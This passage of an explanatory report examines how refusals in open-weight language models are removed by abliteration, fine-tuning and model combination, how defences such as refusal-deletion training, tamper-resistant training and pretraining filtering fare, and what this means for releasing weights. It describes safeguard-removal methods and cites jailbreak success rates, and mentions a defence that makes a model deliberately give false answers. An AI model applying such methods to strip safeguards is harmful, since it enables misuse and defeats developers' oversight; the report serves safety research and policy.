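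| Misaligned training data | Fine-tuning, on downloaded weights or through a provider | Similar data strongly affects some open and closed models and hardly changes others | Answers can stay coherent, but coherence does not show skill at harmful tasks |
| Emulated disalignment | Full token probabilities from a base and an aligned model with the same vocabulary | Works within four older model families, and between the three that share a vocabulary; no test on closed models | Much of the harmful output is abuse, with little sign of competent help |

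## Whether open weights can be made to resist reversal

Someone who downloads a model's weights can use any of these routes, as often as they like, on computers the developer cannot see. Developers can still try to make reversal harder before they release the weights. They can train the model to keep refusing when somebody deletes its refusal direction, train it so that fine-tuning has less effect, or leave dangerous knowledge out of the pre-training data. Researchers have had some success with all three, but have tested them on refusals and knowledge and hardly at all on values.

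### What the developer loses by publishing

A company that runs a model on its own servers can put filters around it, watch for misuse and close accounts. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that a person running a downloaded model can switch such filters off. The developer can't take the model back either. In April 2025, OpenAI returned to an earlier version of GPT-4o after outside testers found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It can't do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open model downloaded over 3 million times a month.

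An attacker can also try as many times as they like, so even a method that rarely works will probably succeed eventually. A company might notice failed attempts on its own servers, but it can't see them on a private computer. Once one attacker succeeds, they can publish the altered model for others to use.

Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model. A defence can therefore only increase the amount of fine-tuning and data needed, and is best judged by the size of that increase.

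### Training refusal to survive deletion

Abliteration works because the model relies heavily on one direction to refuse. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, tried to break this reliance. They fine-tuned models to refuse harmful requests with the refusal direction deleted from their activations, so the models had to learn to refuse without it. The direction shifts as the weights change, so they recomputed it every four training steps.

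They then deleted the direction from the finished models and measured the percentage of harmful requests that received a harmful answer:

| Model | Original | Ordinary refusal training | Refusal training with deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 53.3 | 50.8 | 10.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 85.6 | 70.0 | 21.1 |
| Gemma 7B | 92.8 | 44.2 | 18.8 |

The middle column comes from models trained on the same requests without deletion. It shows that most of the protection in Llama and Mistral came from the deletion rather than the extra examples of refusal. Ordinary refusal training made all three models refuse more when nobody attacked them, and none of them became more harmful after deletion. If the strong claim were true and better refusal training made refusal easier to remove, we would expect the opposite.

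The protection barely changed the models' scores on a general-knowledge test. Llama and Mistral each lost 0.7 points, and Gemma gained 0.4. The protected models also gave fewer harmful answers than the originals under four kinds of jailbreak. The researchers explain this by showing that successful jailbreaks suppress the same direction. They did not test fine-tuning.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, made the deletions less predictable. During training, an activation x became

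x′ = x − q · m · (u · x) u

where u is the refusal direction. The software drew q once for each layer and m for each token, and each was 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. With p = 0.5, a given activation would lose the direction a quarter of the time. The model can't tell in advance where its refusal signal will be missing, so it has to learn to rebuild the signal from whatever remains. Xie and colleagues kept one direction throughout, because they found that recomputing it gave unstable results. Across four model families and six attacks, their training cut success rates by about 95%, with little loss of ability. They explicitly leave fine-tuning attacks out of scope.

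A simpler idea is to change the content of refusals. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, suspected that short stock refusals leave a concentrated trace in the activations that is easy to find and delete. They had GPT-4o write longer refusals to 4,289 harmful requests. Each refusal described the topic neutrally, then declined and gave an ethical reason. They fine-tuned three small models on these refusals and 5,711 ordinary instructions with answers.

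Deleting the refusal direction reduced the original models' refusal rates from 93–100% to 14–21%. The models trained to give longer refusals started at 100% and still refused 91–97% of requests afterwards. The training itself lowered their general knowledge scores by 0.6 to 1.3 points. Deletion then lowered the scores of two of the three models by about another 5 points, so an attacker would have lost more ability and gained far less compliance than with the original models.

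The researchers think the longer refusals spread the signal over more of the activation space. As evidence, they measured the distance between the average activations for harmful and harmless requests, which deletion shrank less in the retrained models. But a larger distance doesn't reliably go with more refusals. After deletion, the averages were 83 units apart in the original Llama-2 7B and only 61 apart in the retrained one, yet the original refused 21% of requests and the retrained model 93%. The defence worked against the deletion they tested, but it is unclear why.

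Other evidence suggests that refusal can be robust without being widely spread. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* cites a study in which adversarial safety training moved one model's refusal to a different layer without making it occupy more dimensions. It also describes defences that do not try to spread refusal. One plants false directions to mislead anyone looking for the real one, and reduced an attack's success on a Llama-3 model from 88.7% to 18%. Another allows refusal to be removed but makes the model fill most of its answers to hazardous requests with false information, which protects against misuse by making the model dishonest. Defences against attacks that look for a refusal direction may lose their value if attackers stop relying on one.

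### Training against fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is harder to defend against because it can change any part of the model. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, train a model against simulated attacks. At each step, their method, called TAR, fine-tunes a temporary copy towards the unwanted behaviour, measures how unsafe the copy has become, and adjusts the original weights to make the next such attack less successful. If θ stands for the weights, the method minimises

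a · average of unsafety(attack(θ)) + b · loss of ability(θ)

where a and b set the balance between the two aims. The developer publishes θ and throws the attacked copies away. The aim is to find weights that work normally but are a bad starting point for anyone who wants to fine-tune them in the wrong direction.

The researchers used this mainly to keep models from regaining knowledge relevant to weapons and cyberattacks. They first suppressed the knowledge, then trained the model to resist relearning it. The table gives accuracy on multiple-choice questions, where guessing scores 25%. The figures after fine-tuning are averages over up to 26 attacks, and the last column shows how the protection affected the model's other knowledge.

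| Area | No defence | Best alternative, after fine-tuning | TAR, after fine-tuning | Other knowledge, before → after protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5 | 61.3 | 35.2 | 67.3 → 54.7 |
| Chemistry | 47.8 | 44.3 | 27.1 | 68.2 → 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 41.3 | 28.6 | 68.2 → 60.7 |

In biology, the attacked model kept only about a fifth of the undefended model's advantage over guessing. But the defense also lowered scores on other knowledge by an average of 10.6 points. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, measured an even larger loss when they used TAR to protect refusals. Their Llama-3.1 8B fell from 68.0% to 47.4% on general knowledge, so few people would choose it over an unprotected model of the same size.

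TAR was also much less effective at preserving refusal than at keeping knowledge suppressed. After fine-tuning attacks, Tamirisa and colleagues' protected model gave harmful answers to 63.9% of requests, compared with 72.5% for an ordinary model, and its conversation rating fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10. They trained the refusal version for 100 steps instead of 750, which may explain part of the difference. But some difference would be expected anyway, because a model may have to relearn many separate facts to regain suppressed knowledge, whereas to stop refusing it only has to prefer one familiar kind of answer over another.

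Kuo and colleagues found that several defences against fine-tuning gave much weaker protection against changes they were not designed for. Combining two kinds of protective training helped against both kinds of change, but the models still refused less often than a model that nobody had attacked. The researchers argue that a safeguard will stay vulnerable if it suppresses harmful answers but leaves the harmful knowledge in place. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that surviving harmful fine-tuning is an incomplete standard for open models, because users who run a model themselves may not need to change its weights.

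### How much a claim of durability is worth

Even against a single kind of attack, a defence's good results can depend on small details of the test. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) re-examined TAR and another defence against fine-tuning, trying to stay within the attacks that each was meant to withstand. The original paper on the second defence had reported that the model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Small changes to the tests, some no greater than the chance variation between repeated runs, made both defences look far weaker.

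The choice of test questions can also mislead. Qi and colleagues found that a model's score on a standard test of dangerous knowledge was sometimes a poor guide to whether the model had lost that knowledge. Methods said to remove information often left it easy to recover. A low score may therefore mean only that the model no longer gives the information in that test's format.

They recommend narrower claims and compare them to the ratings of burglar-resistant safes. The TL-15 rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. It doesn't cover other tools or longer attacks. By this standard, Yu and colleagues have evidence about deletion and four kinds of jailbreak, and Tamirisa and colleagues have evidence about a stated set of fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. Neither result supports a general claim that a model is tamper-proof.

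Qi and colleagues also distinguish deliberate attacks from accidents. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own documents may remove a safeguard without meaning to, and a defence that fails against a determined expert could still prevent such accidents.

### Leaving knowledge out of pre-training

All of these defences start with a model that already has the dangerous ability. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to prevent a model from acquiring it. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text with documents about potentially dangerous biology removed.

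Their filter had two stages. Documents with at most one suspicious keyword, more than 90% of the total, passed straight through. A small classifier then determined which of the rest to remove. The filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model. The keyword list was crude on its own. In the last part of training, it flagged 9.36% of documents, and the classifier cleared nearly half of them. The researchers also trained a model on data filtered by the keyword list alone, accepting that this would remove much harmless science.

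The filtered models scored close to chance on the harder of two tests of the unwanted knowledge, and O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The models withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the relevant scientific text, over ten times as much as the best earlier defences could. Fine-tuning on encyclopedia articles did not restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid circuit breaking, a defence that trains an existing model to scramble its activations on harmful material.

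This resistance is less impressive when measured in money. The fine-tuning took about 17 hours on two powerful processors, and *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts its cost at roughly $200. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more for little extra. They expect the data to be the real obstacle. The collection they used, two others and their accompanying tests cost over $200,000 in total to make, and they guess that an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and expert help. That is plausible for knowledge that few people have written down, but not for anything somebody has already collected.

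Filtering also can't stop a user from supplying the missing knowledge in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer to each question, the models did well. Adding circuit breaking made them worse at using such passages, but no combination of defences withstood every attack. The researchers note that if a search engine can find the passage, the person could have read it without the model. This is a good reply for simple facts, but a weaker one for a capable model that could combine many passages or turn them into a plan.

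It is also unclear how well the method would work on stronger models. The models in the experiment were weaker than other open models of their size, had no training to follow instructions, and were tested only on multiple-choice questions. According to the forum post, nobody has rigorously studied how resistance to tampering changes as models grow. Casper and colleagues report that another team's filtering had little effect on gpt-oss, and that developers publish too few details to explain such differences. They conclude that the effects of filtering seem to last when it covers a whole field of science, but not when it covers a narrow topic. In cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge, filtering might hinder defenders as much as attackers.

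### Why missing knowledge has no opposite

Filtering matters for the alignment paradox because, unlike the other defences, it keeps the model from learning certain facts. Changing the sign of the reward can reverse a model's alignment because the base model could already give both the answers people preferred and the ones they rejected. The reward only distinguishes between these answers, so changing its sign doesn't supply facts the model never learned.

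If a correct answer requires ten facts and the model has a one in four chance of guessing each, it will get all ten right about once in a million attempts. Removing its refusals makes it willing to try but does not improve the odds. Changing the sign of a steering vector doesn't help either, because no direction in the activations represents the right answer. Even reversing a false belief would only rule out one of the four options, leaving three to choose from.

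Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the pretraining data limits the damage a model can do after its refusal is removed, but doesn't make refusal harder to remove. The same limit applies to the base model, which never learned that knowledge either. Robust refusal training protects only the aligned copy, so if the developer also publishes the base model, an attacker can start from that instead.

Filtering has been less reliable at protecting a model's values. O'Brien and colleagues compared their results with those of two other teams, who had filtered out toxic and generally harmful text. Those teams' models were sometimes easier to attack than unfiltered ones, and the few that O'Brien and colleagues tested did not consistently resist fine-tuning any better. The other teams suggested that a model may need to understand bad behaviour to avoid it, which is close to West and Aydin's premise that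 knowing what is good requires knowing what is bad.

O'Brien and colleagues think this applies to tendencies, such as being toxic, complying with harmful requests or following a set of principles, but not to precise knowledge. A tendency requires no rare facts, while technical knowledge comes from a small share of documents that a filter can find. Their hypothesis rests on a comparison of studies that used different models and data, but it fits the experiments on opinions. Liu and colleagues moved one base model almost all the way to either party's answers, and preventing that by filtering would require removing most writing about politics.

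Robust training might protect values better. A developer could train a model to keep its stance while software pushes its activations towards the opposite one, as Yu and colleagues trained models to refuse even with their refusal direction deleted. None of these teams tried it, and it would probably be harder than training a model to keep refusing. Deletion always sets the refusal component to zero, whereas someone steering a value can push with any strength and towards any of several alternatives. Judges can also recognise a refusal more easily than a change in values. Robust training also wouldn't stop a value editor from rewriting the finished answer.

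If such training worked, it would protect whatever values the developer had chosen. Yu and colleagues warn that an operator could use their method to suppress any content it dislikes, harmful or not. A government that published a model with its own account of a disputed territory could use the same technique to stop others from correcting that account.

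## What this means for releasing model weights

A developer who publishes a model's weights should expect someone to soon make a copy that doesn't refuse harmful requests. Defences can make this harder, but nobody has shown that they can stop a determined person who has the weights, and the developer can't take the release back. If the developer also publishes the base model, anyone can use emulated disalignment to combine the two models and get harmful responses. It therefore makes sense to judge a release by what the model can do without its safeguards, since how often the published version refuses hardly matters once they can be removed.

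### OpenAI's worst-case test

OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b this way before publishing it in August 2025. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains that people could fine-tune the model to make it more harmful, so a rigorous assessment has to cover the changes they could feasibly make. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the tests in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They imagined an attacker who had technical expertise and more than a million dollars to spend on computing, but who couldn't train such a model from scratch.

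The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which cut refusals to nearly zero and left its general ability about the same. They then trained copies to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity. They compared these copies with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk level. In biology, "High" means a model gives novices meaningful help towards creating a known threat.

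Testers have to remove a model's safeguards before measuring its ability, because refusals can hide what it can do. On one biology test, the published gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer the questions, while the modified copy scored higher than human experts. The modified copy scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. On four tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average.

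The extra training hardly helped in cybersecurity. The original model had never refused those tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and most of its failures came from poor time management and clumsy use of tools. The researchers estimate that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level problem to solve 75% of them. Someone searching published code for flaws on a private computer could make that many attempts, but doing so on a live system would probably expose the attacker.

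OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the modified copies did not reach "High" in either area, and the company released the model. Testing modified copies gives much better evidence than measuring a refusal rate, but Wallace and colleagues used fairly small training sets and simple tools, so a better-equipped attacker might get more out of the model. The weights will also still be in circulation when fine-tuning methods have improved, and tests in 2025 could not include methods invented later.

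The decision to release gpt-oss rested partly on marginal risk, meaning the danger a release adds beyond that of models people can already download. On most of the biology tests, another open model scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. The researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss but not the other models, so the comparison probably overstates how much danger gpt-oss added.

Marginal risk is a poor standard by itself, though, because small steps add up. If ten releases in a row each raise the best open model's score by 2 points, every developer can truthfully say its model adds little, but the ten together add 20 points. Wallace and colleagues recognise this and recommend also looking at the absolute level of risk.

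### GLM-5.3

The closest successor in 2026 is Anthropic's test of GLM-5.3, carried out after the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) released the model. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, and that the same techniques failed against Anthropic's safeguarded models. Anthropic sells closed models, so it has an interest in this result. The test also compares a model that people can run themselves with a product that its provider protects, so it compares two ways of supplying models as much as the models themselves.

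Other testers agree that GLM-5.3 is unusually capable. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), the security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once. This was Irregular's best recorded result for an openly available model, but it was still behind the leading models.

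Z.ai delayed publishing the weights, citing safety, which a researcher at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI believed was a first for a Chinese lab. According to *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), the company also trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. Only the training is part of the weights, so someone who runs a downloaded copy can leave out the screening and monitoring.

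### Modified copies

By 31 August, two weeks after that report, a start-up had launched a version of GLM-5.3 with its refusals edited out. *AI安全擔憂之際* (SunMedia 商傳媒, 2026) reports that the company is targeting developers who find mainstream models too cautious, and that it still blocks a few kinds of content, such as text about self-harm. The company can block this content because customers use the model through the company, whereas someone who downloads a modified copy has no such limits.

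*Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, hosted more than 6,500 models in July with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored". This is only a rough measure of supply, because a tag doesn't prove that an edit worked, and many of the 6,500 are probably compressed or renamed versions of the same few models. It also doesn't measure how many people use them, or for what.

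Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for making such edits, told Stokel-Walker that removing refusals only "turns a model into an answering machine". This fits the experiments on refusal removal, which mostly produced compliant models rather than malicious ones. But a compliant model is all a person with harmful aims needs, so this is not very reassuring. According to 何映辰's (2026) summary of the article, *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型*, Weidmann attributes most of the demand to legitimate research. Alan Woodward, a security expert, worries about how freely these models circulate but agrees that they help professionals investigate flaws. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the benefits don't outweigh the risks.

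### The case for restricting releases

Zhou and colleagues concluded from their work on emulated disalignment that open access to language models needs rethinking, even for models with safety training. The best argument for their position is that a developer who underestimates a model's dangers cannot take back the weights after releasing them, and such a mistake could do more harm as models become more capable. Waiting a few months has drawbacks too, but a developer who waits can still release the weights later.

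The experiments of Zhou and colleagues give this argument only limited support, because their combined models mostly produced abuse. The abilities of recent models support it better. In a joint report of 20 November 2026 by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China, the two Republican chairs point out that GLM-5.3 could build complete cyberattacks at a level comparable to Claude Mythos Preview. Only five months earlier, Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. The chairs estimate that stripping GLM-5.3's safeguards costs a few thousand dollars in computing. Only one person has to pay this, once, and everyone else can download the result.

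They also describe break-ins at several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. According to public reports, the attacker used an open-source security-testing tool running on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. This is evidence that people use open models in real attacks, but not evidence about removed safeguards, because security testing is a legitimate task that the model might have helped with anyway.

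Much of the chairs' case concerns dependence on China. They compare Chinese models with telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which Congress later had to spend $5 billion replacing. A model would be harder to trace, because a company can download it, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product without mentioning where it came from. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the three companies the committees examined, Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, used Chinese models for work such as customer assistance and programming.

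In the report, the chairs also argue that a company that adopts a model takes on its developers' priorities and assumptions. Ko's experiments partly support this, since the edited Qwen stopped refusing but still tended to answer that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic. But this argument is about who makes open models. The chairs complain that the United States has no competitive open alternative, and their first group of recommendations is about building one.

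### The case for publishing weights

Most of what researchers know about refusal comes from open models. Arditi and colleagues needed to read and change activations in 13 of them to find the refusal direction, and Yu and colleagues needed weights to train a model that keeps refusing when that direction is removed. If developers published no weights, only their own staff could do this work, and outsiders would have to rely on companies' claims about how robust their safety training is.

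Open models also limit the power of the companies that make closed ones. In *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026), Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute calls preventing mass concentration of power the clearest argument for open models. They also usually cost less to use, and a hospital can run one on its own computers without sending patients' records to anybody. A downloaded model stays as it is, so its users don't have to accept a provider's changes as customers of a closed model do.

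Local control of a model matters especially for its values. Reversing a model's values, which West and Aydin worry people can do, can be good or bad depending on what those values were. With open weights, a Taiwanese school can retrain a Chinese model on the school's own account of Taiwan's history. With a closed model, the school could write its own instructions, but the provider would decide how far the model followed them.

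Refusals can also hinder defenders. In July 2026, Hugging Face used an earlier open Z.ai model, GLM-5.2, against an attack after a commercial model refused to help, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026). The attackers were agents running on OpenAI's closed models. Wei (2026), in *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed*, argues that the episode shows closed models aren't inherently safer. One incident can't establish which kind of model causes more harm, but it shows that keeping the weights private doesn't prevent every serious failure.

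Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, questions how much danger they add. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) revisits his earlier claim that the world would have been more or less fine if Claude Mythos had been released with open weights in April. He expected attacks to accelerate but did not expect a new kind of disaster, and he pointed out that little had visibly changed in the month after GLM-5.3's weights were released. Many critical software flaws then became public in October. Lambert still mostly stands by his view, though he says he is nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" is the right word.

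His evidence doesn't quite fit the claim about April. Anthropic had given trusted defenders access to Mythos Preview first, and they used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, so GLM-5.3 came out after five months of preparation. If its release went fairly well, the decision not to publish a similar model earlier may be part of the reason.

Releasing an open model adds more risk when closed models with the same abilities are harder to jailbreak, even if the open model stays the same. Supporters of openness also argue that an attacker who can't get an open model will jailbreak a closed one. This was a good argument when any expert could do so in minutes, but it gets weaker as jailbreaking gets harder. Suppose 80% of attackers could get the help they want from an open model. If 70% could also get it from a closed one, the open release raises the share who get help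 by at most 10 percentage points, but if only 10% could, it raises that share by up to 70.

### What closed weights do not prevent

Keeping weights private does not stop a value editor, which needs only the finished answers. Kaunismaa and colleagues also showed that an open model can gain dangerous abilities from a safeguarded model's harmless answers. According to the House report, major Chinese developers have done such copying on a larger scale, using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of leading American models and reproduce their capabilities. If that is right, today's open models got some of their abilities from closed models through the ordinary interface.

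Both routes usually need an open model, either to do the editing or to learn from the answers, so fewer open releases would make them somewhat harder. But a value editor can be a small model, and suitable ones have been available for years. Even if a government stopped all new releases, people could still build editors from the old ones. Restrictions make more sense for the most capable models than for open weights in general.

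### The rules in force

The European Union's AI Act regulates open models more lightly than closed ones. Every provider of a general-purpose model must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Providers must also keep technical documentation for regulators and give information to companies that build on the model, but Article 53 waives these two duties if the model has a free and open-source licence and its weights, architecture and instructions for use are public.

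The waiver doesn't cover models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Article 55 requires the provider to evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, to assess and reduce the risks, and to report serious incidents. It doesn't explicitly require testing the model with its safeguards removed, but a provider probably can't assess an open model properly without doing so.

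The threshold measures computation and not danger. A common estimate is

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens

Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. Training a model that uses 32 billion parameters per token on 15 trillion tokens takes about 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a third of the threshold, even if the model has a trillion parameters in total. The European Commission can still designate such a model as posing a systemic risk because of its capabilities.

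These duties mostly don't apply to modified copies. Under guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, a person who modifies a model generally becomes its provider only if the change uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that.

US President Trump signed an order in June 2026 that asks companies to show the government powerful new models before release (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The resulting framework leaves out open models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). The Chinese state news agency Xinhua (新华网) reports in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) that the framework asks for voluntary testing only of closed American models with the most advanced cyber abilities, though open models might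 face review later if they make a breakthrough. The government had not published the framework's text by 13 October (Conner, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, 2026).

This exemption is hard to justify on safety grounds, because testing before release matters most when nobody can withdraw the model afterwards. Tests of closed models wouldn't tell the government whether a particular open model had caught up, though the exemption's defenders could argue that closed models are ahead, so testing them reveals new dangers first. Competition with China seems to shape American policy more than the risks of open weights do. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes legislation that would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

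China's main rules, the 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI services, require services offered to the public in mainland China to uphold "core socialist values". They don't cover organisations that develop a model without offering it to the public there. The House report notes that the State Council, China's cabinet, has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". It also mentions that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models, so this policy may change.

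### Options between open and closed

Developers and governments can do several things short of a ban, and each one deals with a different part of the problem.

With staged release, a developer gives a model to a few trusted users first, then offers it as a service, and publishes the weights last. The developer can stop at any point before publishing the weights. Defenders also get time to fix the flaws the model finds, as they did with Mythos Preview. But the benefit depends on what rivals do, because open models trail closed ones by only a few months. If a developer holds back its weights for a year, someone else may publish an equally capable model in that time. Staged release works best if the developer uses the delay to test modified copies, as OpenAI did, and is willing to cancel the release if the results are bad.

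Withholding the base model is easy and removes one of the two models that emulated disalignment needs, but it prevents little else. OpenAI published gpt-oss only in its aligned form, and Wallace and colleagues still removed nearly all of its refusals. An attacker might also replace the missing model with another family's base model that has the same vocabulary, as Zhou and colleagues did. Withholding base models also hinders research. Reblitz-Richardson could show that a model's moral distinctions came before its refusals only because the developer of OLMo publishes copies from throughout training. For a weak model, the harm to research is probably larger than the benefit of withholding.

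Filtering the training data is the only one of these measures that still affects a modified copy, but it has to be thorough, and the developer has to decide to do it before training begins. OpenAI cut several biology datasets to about half their size for gpt-oss. After the same training against refusal, gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, which had the full datasets. A model can still learn a fact from the half that remains. O'Brien and colleagues got much stronger results by trying to remove all the relevant documents.

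Duties on hosting platforms would apply after a model's weights are released. Hugging Face already forbids models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. In early October it removed a version of GLM-5.3 that its creator had advertised for offensive use. But Stokel-Walker found other unrestricted models by the same creator still on the site, and the company didn't answer questions about the difference. Creators can easily evade a rule based on advertising by changing a model's description. A rule against every model with its refusals removed would be clearer, but it would also ban the copies that researchers make to study refusal.

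Platforms could instead limit such models to users who identify themselves and state a purpose. Determined attackers would get around this by editing a model themselves or sharing copies elsewhere. The requirement could still stop some less skilled attackers, who benefit most from ready-made copies. In Young's comparison of edited models, the copies other people had published refused far less than the ones he made himself. Arditi, whose work made abliteration possible, told Stokel-Walker that he feels "a bit torn". He would like a middle way that lets people adapt a model to their needs without removing all of its safeguards.
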